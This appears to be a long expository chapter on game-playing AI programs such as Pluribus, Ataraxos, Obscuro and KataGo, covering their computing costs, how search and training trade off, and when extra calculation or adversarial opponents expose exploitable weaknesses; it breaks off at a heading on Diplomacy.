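*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In one, Pluribus played against five professionals, drawn each day from a group of 13, and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the other, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each, and the copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand from them, with a standard error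 of 15.

Ten thousand hands would normally be far too few to separate skill from luck. The results rely on a method that removes some of the luck, for instance by crediting Pluribus with the average result of all the actions it might have chosen at random. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), this reduces the variance about ninefold, so 10,000 hands give about as much information as 90,000 would without it.

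Even so, the evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. A program with no edge would have had a 0.028 probability of doing as well as Pluribus in the first experiment and 0.014 in the second. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which consider only whether Pluribus was better, and a two-sided test of the first result would just miss the usual 5% standard. But such a program would do this well in both experiments only about once in 2,500 attempts. Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that he would "certainly characterize that as a superhuman performance", and the two results together make that description reasonable.

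The professionals who played Pluribus also had less chance to find weaknesses than Libratus's opponents. They played a twelfth as many hands in each experiment, and the organizers asked them not to discuss the first experiment with anyone until it ended. Pluribus's steady results suggest that nobody found a serious flaw, but the results can't show that a team with months to prepare would also have failed.

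Pluribus lacked the guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in a two-player game, and with six players self-play may never reach an equilibrium. Regret minimisation still ensures that, in the long run, each copy of Pluribus does as well on average in training against the other copies as the best single strategy would have done against them. This guarantee does not extend to play against other opponents. Brown and Sandholm therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating strong players.

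Pluribus's success shows that a program can play very well in a large game without a theorem guaranteeing its performance, so the lack of a guarantee is not in itself a reason to expect failure. It is less clear how far the result extends to other games, because six-player poker avoids much of what makes games with many players difficult. The rules forbid players to cooperate against someone, and the copies of Pluribus had no means of doing so. Good players also fold most hands at their first decision, so the later and more expensive rounds often involve only two or three people. Players cannot make deals or promises. Pluribus is therefore good evidence about games in which several people compete separately, but much weaker evidence about games in which success depends on alliances.

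### What the computing figures count

The table gives the calculation that went into each program's strategy before play.

| Program | Game | Core-hours before play | Calculation during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | Two-player limit | 7.9 million | None |
| Baby Tartanian8 (2016) | Two-player no-limit | About 2 million | None |
| DeepStack (2017) | Two-player no-limit | Over 1 million | Search to a limited depth |
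| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit | About 3 million | Search to the end of the hand, 700 cores per game |
| Modicum (2018) | Two-player no-limit | 700 | Depth-limited search, 4 cores |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit | 12,400 | Depth-limited search, 28 cores |

Carnegie Mellon University reported in its announcement of Pluribus that Libratus used around 15 million core-hours, while Brown gives 3 million. The supplement to the 2017 Science paper accounts for most of the difference. It lists about 12 million core-hours for the whole project, of which roughly 3 million went into blueprints, so Brown's figure covers the blueprints alone. Subgame solving during the match used 1.5 million, and the nightly improvements used another 1.5 million. Some of the remaining 6 million went into exploratory experiments.

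The university's figure of 15 million core hours does not match any total in the supplement. Libratus used only 14 of the 28 cores in each machine because memory access was the bottleneck, and counting the idle cores would give 24 million. The university also announced that Libratus used 1,400 cores in live play. That figure matches the 50 machines that ran a single game, if idle cores are counted. Each of the four professionals played two games at once, so the match used 400 machines.

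The comparison between the two programs depends on which figures are used. Comparing 15 million core-hours with Pluribus's 12,400 suggests that Pluribus needed about 1,200 times less computation. For the blueprints alone, the difference was about 240 times, which is still remarkable for a game with three times as many players.

Press accounts of Pluribus contain smaller errors. The program trained for eight days on a 64-core server and used up to 512 GB of memory. Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the server would have cost about $144. *Upping the Ante* reports that Pluribus was trained on an off-the-shelf laptop, but Modicum was the program that needed only a typical laptop's resources. Thirteen professionals took turns at the table with five humans, not 15 as Scientific American reports. The other two played only in the other experiment.

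The $144 also covers only one successful training run. It excludes failed experiments, years of salaries and the cost of the earlier programs from which Brown and Sandholm learned what to run.

Faster computers explain very little of the fall in the amount of computing needed. Modicum came two years after Baby Tartanian8 and beat it with about 2,900 times less training. At the long-run rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a dollar bought only about 2.25 times as much computing after two years. Modicum did not simply move the work from training to play, either. Four cores working for 20 seconds use 80 core-seconds per hand, so Modicum would have to play about 90 million hands to use the two million core-hours that Baby Tartanian8 spent on training. The saving comes mostly from working out details only for situations that arise. This was a large, sudden improvement in one game, so projecting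 it forward as an annual rate would be unwise.

### Twenty seconds of search

Brown, then working on reasoning models at OpenAI, said at the TED AI conference in October 2024 that letting a poker program compute for 20 seconds a hand had improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

The talk's claim would have been hard to test directly. Brown puts the cost of training Libratus at about $100,000, so 100,000 times as much training would have cost $10 billion. The closest published figure is in the supplement to the Pluribus paper, where Brown and Sandholm write that depth-limited search reduces the computing and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). They offer this as an estimate because measuring each improvement separately would have been too expensive. They also appear to be comparing depth-limited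 search with search to the end of the hand, whereas the talk compares search with no search.

The best direct measurement of how much training search can replace is Modicum's match with Baby Tartanian8, a program with about 2,900 times as much training. Modicum lost by 57 without search and won by 6 with it. Twenty seconds of search therefore made up for a training gap of a few thousand times, and perhaps more, although the programs differed in other ways too. The measurements support Brown's general point but do not establish the figure of 100,000.

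In Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown predicted "huge, huge gains" for language models if someone found a truly general way to use extra computation when answering. He added that the methods used in poker and Go, which both have exact rules and a clear score, had always been "relatively domain specific".

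## Games with far more hidden information than poker

Poker programs search by reasoning about every hand a player could hold, and Texas hold'em has only 1,326 of them. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which allows more than 10<sup>33</sup> configurations. Listing them all at a billion per second would take about 30 million billion years.

Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, and Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, now search without the full list, and each has beaten the leading human player of its game. In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board.

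### Reasoning about what the other player knows

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. The number of positions consistent with what a player has seen is often a million and can reach a billion. A computer can store a million positions, but the search methods that worked in poker need a much larger set, because they must also account for what each player thinks the other might be thinking.

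Suppose Ann and Bob each receive a whole number from 1 to 100, and both know that their numbers are consecutive. Ann has 50, so Bob must have 49 or 51. But if he has 51, he thinks she might have 52, and if she had 52, she would think he might have 53. This reasoning eventually extends to 99 pairs of numbers, although Ann considers only two of them possible. Game theorists call these 99 pairs a common-knowledge set.

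In two-player Texas hold'em, this set has at most about 1.6 million members, one for each pair of hands the players could hold. In Fog of War chess, it can have 10<sup>18</sup>. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Obscuro, show in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that after only two moves by each side, nine levels of "I think that you think" can connect two positions that look nothing alike. Stratego has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, one of the builders of Ataraxos, as saying that poker techniques could not cope with the game's explosion of possible universes.

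### How Ataraxos learns

In Stratego, a player attacks by moving onto an enemy piece. Both pieces are revealed, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. Capturing the enemy's flag wins the game.

Ataraxos learns by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. One neural network arranges the pieces, and another chooses moves and predicts who will win. Training makes the networks more likely to repeat choices that led to wins. In a game with hidden information, this can lead the program and its copy to keep changing strategies to counter each other without ever settling, as in matching pennies.

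Sokota and colleagues damp these cycles by limiting how far each update can change the strategy and by pulling the strategy toward random play. They start with large updates and a strong pull, then gradually reduce both. When they weakened the pull too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then it settled into a narrow range of play, could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

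The finished program still varies its play a good deal. It surrounds its flag with bombs in about two-thirds of its starting arrangements, so an opponent who always expects bombs will be wrong about a third of the time. Leaving the flag unsurrounded is the same kind of bluff as Ann's bets with worthless hands.

A third network, the belief network, learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. It trains on games the program plays against itself, so every guess can be checked against the actual pieces. MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* relays a suggestion that Ataraxos could one day help people make real decisions that involve hidden information. Training a belief network for those decisions would require a similar supply of correct answers. Home sellers, for example, rarely reveal afterwards the lowest price they would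 have accepted, and simulated sellers are useful only if their secret limits resemble those of real sellers.

### One update per move

During a match, Ataraxos adjusts its strategy before every move. If it has 20 legal moves, it does the following:

1. The belief network generates about 50 plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each legal move and each arrangement, the program plays the game forward 40 moves, counting both sides, with the move network choosing for both players. It then estimates the chance of winning from the resulting position.
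3. It averages these estimates for each legal move.
4. It shifts its strategy toward the moves with the best averages, as in a single training update, and picks a move at random from the new strategy.

Suppose the move network and a random player would each be equally likely to choose either of two moves. If the search finds that one move is one percentage point more likely to win, Ataraxos plays it about 71% of the time. If the gap is five percentage points, it plays that move 99% of the time. The update also keeps the strategy close to the move network's. Without this constraint, search made Ataraxos much weaker.

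These simulations assume that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would, just as Pluribus's simulations assumed that its opponents played like Pluribus. Ataraxos does not predict how a particular person plays.

### The matches

Ataraxos played 20 online games in July 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch player with four world championships and more than 600 weeks as world number one. It won 15, lost one and drew four, a score of 85% if draws count as half a win. If the games were independent, a program with no advantage would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 4,000 attempts.

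The games were not independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach between them. The series lasted three weeks, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. Sokota and colleagues also paid him extra for each win and draw. Attendees at the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against the program and won two.

The same team applied its method to three other games. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, they first tested the program without search because they had not finished training the belief network. It beat three of the four top-ranked players in 50-game series. Its narrowest win was against Niemeijer, by 26 to 21 with three draws. He then played the version with search and lost by 31 to 14 with five draws. Counting draws as half a win, the program's score rose from 55% to 67%, but chance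 could plausibly explain a gain of that size over so few games. On the other hand, Niemeijer may have had an advantage in the second series, because he had already learned something about the program's starting arrangements, which both versions shared.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The team played 10,000 games for each setting. In the five-player game, copies of Ataraxos got a perfect score in 27% of games when none of them used search, 39% when one did and 58% when all five did. Search helped much less in the two-player game, where it raised the share of perfect games from 70% to 78%.

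Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a team whose members see different things is extremely hard in the worst case, but these results show that a program can do very well in one such game. Its partners, however, played exactly as it expected. A human partner might give hints by different conventions, and the Hanabi results do not measure how well Ataraxos would cope with that. Bridge partners also communicate through their bids, but Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that the AI that beat bridge champions in 2022 played a version without bidding.

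Dou dizhu is a popular Chinese card game in which one player competes against a team of two. Ataraxos beat the two leading dou dizhu programs but did not play against people.

### What a second of search is worth

Chess players and many others measure skill by Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

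1/(1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Sokota and colleagues measured Ataraxos's playing strength with different amounts of search. The times in the table are for one Nvidia H100, a processor that AI companies commonly use. The last column converts the ratings with the formula above.

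| Search | Seconds per move | Elo | 95% interval | Expected score against no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 2095 | 2091–2100 | 50% |
| 200 simulations, 10 moves ahead | 0.26 | 2169 | 2153–2186 | 60% |
| 1,000 simulations, 10 moves ahead | 0.46 | 2189 | 2165–2215 | 63% |
| 200 simulations, 40 moves ahead | 0.50 | 2189 | 2164–2216 | 63% |
| 1,000 simulations, 40 moves ahead | 1.26 | 2218 | 2177–2266 | 67% |

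Searching for a quarter of a second clearly helps. The benefit of searching longer is less certain, because the intervals for all four kinds of search overlap and the 49-point gain from 0.26 to 1.26 seconds is only about twice its standard error.

Searching for 1.26 seconds gains Ataraxos 123 Elo points over not searching. Its 85% score against Niemeijer corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, so on this scale it would still have scored about 74% against him without search. This is a rough guess, since Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo can mislead in Stratego, where heavy randomization narrows the margins between players. But it suggests that most of Ataraxos's lead came from training, as do its wins without search in Barrage Stratego.

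The quality of the program's guesses about hidden pieces also matters. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the belief network with the beliefs that would be correct if the opponent arranged and moved pieces at random, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 2148, although the search took almost as long. A 70-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 60%. The intervals again overlap slightly, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Both versions had the same information about the board, but the belief network gave more accurate guesses. Calculation can therefore partly make up for hidden information when the opponent's past moves contain evidence about it and the program has learned to use that evidence.

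Longer search would eventually stop helping, because more simulations make the estimates for each move more accurate but the program still makes only one update. Sokota and colleagues note that this limits the possible improvement, and they think a more sophisticated search could keep using extra computation.

### DeepNash and the price of training

Google DeepMind's program DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego in 2022 without using search. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon and ranked among the top three players there. But Sokota and colleagues note that most strong players had already left the site, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses that a program might repeat. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine,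 losing to Niemeijer and most of the other highest-ranked players it faced.

Sokota and colleagues estimate that, at 2025 hardware rental prices, training their program Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 and training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. For Ataraxos, they counted 16 H100s for a week of self-play and four H100s for another four days to train the belief network. For DeepNash, DeepMind's paper reported the use of 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips, and one of the paper's authors recalled that training took two to three months on the third generation of the chip.

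The higher figure therefore depends on one person's memory, and the rival program's developers calculated it. But even if it were ten times too high, DeepNash would still have cost nearly 40 times as much as their program. The developers asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Better hardware explains only part of the difference. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games and Ataraxos on about 160 million, or 34 times fewer, which faster chips cannot explain. The cost per game also fell by a factor of roughly 11 to 16, because of both newer chips and better software, including a simulator designed to update about ten million boards a second.

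Ataraxos learned only from moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which were at most about a quarter of the total. Ignoring the rest made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast, and the program also learned more from each game and ended up stronger.

### Obscuro's shortcut

Obscuro does almost all of its computation during play. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has observed, usually up to a million, and draws a random sample of at most a few hundred. It combines these with its calculations from the previous move to build a small game, then finds an approximate equilibrium of that game by regret minimization. Until its time runs out, it keeps extending the game along the lines that good play would probably follow and updating the equilibrium as the game grows.

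To keep the small game manageable, Obscuro leaves out any position if it can deduce that its opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. In the number example, this would cut Ann's 99 pairs to six: the two she considers possible, two more that Bob might consider possible, and another two that he might think she considers possible. The shortcut can discard relevant positions, so it lacks the guarantees of poker search.

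Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program, which Zhang and Sandholm had built themselves. It also won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength. Zhang and Sandholm excluded another 17 games for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose.

In August 2024 Obscuro played 20 games over two days against the top-ranked player on chess.com, who could study the first ten overnight. It won 16 and lost four. This is strong evidence that it was the better player, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for its true score runs from about 58% to 92%.

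Zhang and Sandholm measured the effect of thinking time much more precisely, with 10,000 games for each comparison. With an eighth of a second per move, the program scored 56.4% against the version with a sixteenth, an advantage of about 45 Elo points. Doubling the time from eight seconds to sixteen gave a score of 52.3%, or 16 points. The five doublings from half a second to sixteen seconds add up to about 100 points.

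One change to the program improved its play more than those five doublings did. Obscuro randomizes among at most three of the moves in its computed strategy, rather than all of them, and only when it calculates that doing so is safe. The version with this rule scored 70.2% against one without it, a difference of about 150 points.

Obscuro also borrowed the position evaluator of Stockfish, a leading program for ordinary chess. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced this evaluator with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the original scored 81.9% against the weakened version. Decades of work on ordinary chess, which has no hidden information, thus helped Obscuro run on consumer hardware. Most games with hidden information, like most negotiations, have no such related game to borrow from.

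### General learning methods against specialized ones

Ataraxos learns by a policy gradient method, a general technique that makes a network more likely to repeat choices that did better than expected. Many researchers thought such methods were unreliable in games with hidden information, because of the cycles described above, and developed specialized alternatives from game theory. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*.

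They compared three general methods with four others, including R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash. The test games were Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. For each game and method, they tried 50 settings, then ran the best five again from scratch. Each of the 7,000 training runs had ten million steps of play, so no method could win simply by playing more.

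Researchers had usually compared such methods by playing them against each other or by calculating exploitability in tiny games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly in games with up to about 30 billion states. In the five games they tested, the specialized methods occasionally matched the general ones but never outperformed them, and most did much worse.

Samuel Sokota, who worked on both this study and Ataraxos, said in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the field had not done the engineering needed to tell which algorithms worked. If so, some of the computation used for specialized methods was wasted because nobody had a good way to measure the results.

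The study acknowledges that its comparison has limits. Four of the five games are similar, and the study left many newer versions of the specialized methods untested. Preliminary experiments also suggested that every method would keep improving beyond ten million steps, so longer training could change their ranking. Four of the researchers also built Ataraxos, and one of the winning methods was Sokota's.

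The study tested a version of regret minimization that trains neural networks, so its results also are not evidence against the older version Libratus used, which stores a separate strategy for every information set. Rudolph and colleagues used the older version to compute near-perfect opponents for their test games. It works well when the information sets fit in memory, but Stratego has too many to store.

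### Search in competitive Pokémon

In the official two-on-two format of competitive Pokémon, both players choose actions at the same time, and each may have hundreds of options. Because of chance, a single pair of choices can have hundreds of possible outcomes. Each player also secretly picks four of six creatures to bring and hides how strong and fast each one is. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) combined a small neural network with the kind of equilibrium search that worked in poker.

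Without search, the network lost to a simple program that looked one turn ahead and counted material. It was much stronger with search. Further training soon stopped helping. After 32 rounds of self-play, eight more rounds produced a version that scored only 50.8% against the earlier one over 1,024 games. Yu used far less hardware than the best-known projects, so a larger network with more data might have kept improving.

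How much extra search helped depended on how the program used it. Quadrupling the search budget without any other change gave a score of 50.8% against the original, which was no clear gain. Much of the extra search went into considering more options, which the network could not evaluate well enough for the program to benefit. When Yu also made the program look further ahead and solve each position more precisely, the score rose to as much as 63.7%, at four to six times the original running time.

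Two versions then played people on a public website. The original took about 2.7 seconds per decision and won 53% of its games. A version with more search, which had scored 59.6% against the original in tests, took about 23 seconds per decision and won 56%. Under the Elo formula, it should have won about 62%. Yu found no noticeable benefit from the extra search, but the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points, so these games could easily have failed to show a real benefit.

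The two versions together won 59% of their 150 best-of-three sets. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that the website matches people with opponents of similar strength, so almost anyone competent wins about half the time. This makes the program's rating more informative than its win rate. The rating mostly stayed between 1350 and 1400, while its opponents averaged about 1320. The program briefly reached the top 500, so it is a good player but far from superhuman.

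Yu also compared the program with a version whose search did not compute an equilibrium. The two were about equal when they played each other, with a score of 51.7% over 2,048 games, but those games did not reveal that the version without an equilibrium was much easier to exploit. An opponent that could see both a program's strategy and the game's hidden information won 84% of its games against that version, but only 50% against the version with an equilibrium.

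## When more computation made play worse

A weakness like the one in Yu's Pokémon program may not show until an opponent looks for it, and extra calculation can create one.

### Re-solving with a fixed belief

In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show how a program can make a good strategy worse by calculating further. Their example is a version of matching pennies in which Bob pays Ann 1p if both coins show heads, 2p if both show tails and nothing if they differ.

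If Ann shows heads with probability *p*, she averages *p* pence when Bob shows heads and 2(1 − *p*) pence when he shows tails. The two averages are equal when *p* is two-thirds, so by showing heads two-thirds of the time she guarantees herself an average of two-thirds of a penny. Bob's best strategy is also to show heads two-thirds of the time.

Suppose Ann's program has this equilibrium as its blueprint and spends the time before her move trying to improve on it. The simplest way is to assume that Bob follows his half of the blueprint and look for Ann's best reply. Heads then earns 1p two-thirds of the time, and tails earns 2p one-third of the time, so both average two-thirds of a penny. Always showing heads looks as good as any other choice, so the program may settle on it, but Ann then gets nothing if Bob switches to tails.

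Small errors in the blueprint make this more likely. If the blueprint has Bob showing heads 68% of the time, heads earns Ann 0.68p on average and tails 0.64p, so her best reply is heads every time. The longer the program calculates, the closer it gets to that reply, and the more Bob can gain by changing his play.

Researchers call this kind of re-solving unsafe. The safe kind lets Bob reconsider his earlier choice, using the same device as Libratus. After Bob puts down his coin, he can play on against Ann's new strategy or stop and pay what his choice would have cost him against her blueprint, two-thirds of a penny for either heads or tails. If Ann's new strategy is always heads, Bob stops when he has heads and plays on when he has tails, so Ann gains nothing in the first case and loses two-thirds of a penny in the second. The program therefore rejects the change. The safe method can only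 return the blueprint in a game this small, but it can correct mistakes in longer games, and an exact solution is never more exploitable than the blueprint.

Kubicek and colleagues adapted both methods to neural networks, for games with too many positions to list. Their program trained further on the current position for 10 or 30 seconds before each decision. It won over 80% of its Battleship games against an opponent that spent the same extra time on general training from the start of the game, so the gain came from focusing the training on the current position.

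In early experiments, what the network learned about one position made it play worse in others, so Kubicek and colleagues reset it after every game. More time also seemed to hinder a version of the search that considered only positions consistent with what the player had seen. This could be because that version leaves out positions that the opponent may still think possible.

In three small games, where a computer can calculate exploitability exactly, the safe method greatly improved weak blueprints but made the strongest ones slightly worse in two of the games. Kubicek and colleagues suspect this happened because the calculation had not finished and the network's estimates were noisy. In the large games, the unsafe method often did better than the safe one, but its opponents there were blueprints from other training runs, which did not search for weaknesses.

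A simpler protection is to penalize the program for moving away from its blueprint. Let *ε* be the blueprint's exploitability, added up over both players, *η* the strength of the penalty and *M* the largest payoff. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the program re-solves the whole game, the exploitability of the result is at most

*ε* + *M*√(4*ε*/*η*).

With payoffs of up to 1 and the researchers' penalty of 0.2, the exploitability of a blueprint that starts at 0.0002 can rise to at most about 0.063. For a blueprint that starts at 0.02, the limit is 0.65, which is hardly any protection. If the program re-solves only part of the game, the total can exceed the limit. In tests on the modified matching pennies, the penalty still kept the strategy close to equilibrium, but play drifted toward an exploitable best reply when the researchers let the reference strategy change along with the new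 one.

### Search without a penalty

Ataraxos, the Stratego program, uses such a penalty when it searches. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for leaving the move network's strategy and kept the amount of search the same, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733. Its rating without search was 2095. By the Elo formula, the version that searched without the penalty would score only about 11% against the version that did not search.

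Sokota and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning the search adapted to quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share. The simulations use the move network for both sides, so a move can look strong merely because the network answers it badly. The penalty limits how much the program acts on such a result. In the earlier example of two moves one percentage point apart, Ataraxos chose the better-looking move 71% of the time. Without the penalty, it would choose that move more than 99.9% of the time, even if the gain existed only against its own network.

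### More detailed models of poker

Before poker programs could re-solve hands during play, their developers used extra computing power mainly to solve more detailed abstractions (simplified versions) of the game. They assumed that a strategy would improve as the abstraction came closer to the real game. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that this assumption can fail.

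Waugh and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. For the no-limit version, they solved simplified games that allowed both players only certain bets, then calculated how much a perfect opponent could win against the first player's strategy in the full game. The figures are in thousandths of a chip per hand.

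| Bets in the simplified game | Exploitability in the real game |
|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 255.4 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 |

The most detailed version did best, but adding the pot-sized bet to the simplest one raised the strategy's exploitability by more than half. Adding information about cards could also increase exploitability. In the limit version of the game, it rose from 272.2 to 359.9 thousandths of the smaller fixed bet when both players in the simplified game could tell a jack from a queen.

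A small game shows how this happens. Ann chooses A or B, and Bob chooses one of four actions without seeing her choice. The table lists how much Bob pays Ann for each pair of choices.

| | Bob plays *a* | Bob plays *b* | Bob plays *c* | Bob plays *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Ann plays B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose Ann's program includes only her action B and Bob's action *c*. It plays B, which earns at least 5 whatever the real Bob does. If its developers add A, the program switches to A every time, because it assumes Bob can only play *c*, against which A earns 8 and B earns 5. The real Bob then plays *d*, and Ann earns nothing.

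Adding only some of Bob's actions can also make play worse. If the program includes both of Ann's actions but only *a* and *b* for Bob, it can choose any strategy that plays B at least five-eighths of the time, and all of these guarantee at least 3.75 against the real Bob. Adding *c* makes B less attractive, so the program plays it only six times in eleven, which guarantees about 3.27. The program still leaves out *d*, the action that makes it dangerous to play A so often.

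Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that, roughly speaking, the program with the largest simplified game had won the computer poker competition every year. Extra detail may well have helped in those matches, but a program can do well in matches and still be highly exploitable, as Polaris was.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to estimate a bot's exploitability in full-size two-player no-limit hold'em. Their test program looks up what the bot would do with every possible hand and uses this to calculate the exact odds of each hand from the bets so far. It then chooses the action that would earn the most, assuming that either the bot folds at once or neither side bets again. A perfect opponent would win at least as much as the test program, so the program's winnings give a minimum for the bot's exploitability.

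All four competition programs tested lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Yet when the top three programs of the 2016 competition played one another, the margins between them were less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although it had lost to Slumbot, which was also tested.

These programs followed strategies computed before play. Most of their losses came from treating different hands as identical, since the test program won heavily even when it could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips. Lisý and Bowling therefore tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy included only those two bet sizes. An opponent limited to the same bets could win at most 90 from it, but the test program won 2,403 by using other sizes.

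### The attacks on Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board that both can see, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. By 2022, Go programs had played better than any human for years. That year, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult its neural network. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

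KataGo can beat the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, but the attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at that setting. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

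More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million. The larger search is about 2,400 times the original one and would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Searching more than 600 positions did not help the attacker and may have made it play worse. Wang and colleagues think its strategy did not require looking further ahead. Its search also modeled KataGo as playing without search, although KataGo was searching.

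In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The new version soon beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new version, which was examining 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was the KataGo developers' own training against attacks, which by then included more examples. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The added training made the attack harder but did not stop it.

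The second defense consisted of nine rounds of training in which the attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to counter it. The final version reliably beat the earlier attackers when it searched. But a newly trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. The third defense used a different type of neural network, in case the usual design caused KataGo's trouble with rings, but ring attacks beat that version too.

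These results cover KataGo versions up to May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks as evidence of flaws in KataGo but does not retest them.

KataGo's weakness cannot come from hidden information, because Go has none. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges, because nothing leads its copies to create them. It can become far stronger than any human and still be easy to exploit. People can explain the defense against rings to a novice, yet Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the flaw, even though many professionals had used KataGo since 2019. A few weeks of games against human champions, such as those Libratus and Ataraxos played, therefore cannot rule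 out similar weaknesses.

### When the model of the opponent is right

The extra calculation in these cases relied on a wrong model of the opponent or the game. Ann's program assumed that Bob would not change his strategy, Ataraxos's search assumed that other players would respond as its own network would, and the poker programs left out some bets and treated some different cards as the same. If the wrong model causes the harm, the same extra detail should help when the model is right. We can check this with Waugh and colleagues' figures for limit Leduc hold'em. The simplified opponent in the table knows their own card but notices only whether the shared card matches it.

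| What the program takes into account about the cards | Exploitability when it plans against the simplified opponent | Exploitability when it plans against the real opponent |
|---|---|---|
| King or not, and whether the shared card makes a pair | 274.1 | 69.0 |
| Its exact card, and whether the shared card makes a pair | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| Both cards exactly | 491.0 | 0 |

A simplified game can have several equilibria, some less exploitable than others. Even with the least exploitable equilibrium, the figures against the simplified opponent rise from 273.8 to 357.7 to 482.7.

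Waugh and colleagues proved that the values in the last column can never rise as the program takes more into account. When the program includes everything the opponent can know and do, it maximizes the result it can actually guarantee, and giving it more options cannot lower that maximum. In full-size poker this calculation was usually too large, so more computing power could help directly. But the calculation also needs a complete list of what the opponent can know and do, which the rules of poker supply.

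## Negotiation games and language models as players

Diplomacy is a board game about the European powers just before the First World War. Its rules, like those of poker, specify everything an opponent can do. But its seven players need one another's help, and the rules don't determine which plan a possible ally will prefer.

The Diplomacy map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers, and a player who controls 18 centers wins. An attack usually needs support from a second unit, which can belong to another player. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and can make any promises they like, none of them binding. They then reveal their orders simultaneously.

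If a game ends without a winner, a common scoring system divides one point among the players in proportion to the square of the number of centers each holds. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would get 66%, 23% and 11% of the point. Over many games, seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Self-play with two players and with seven

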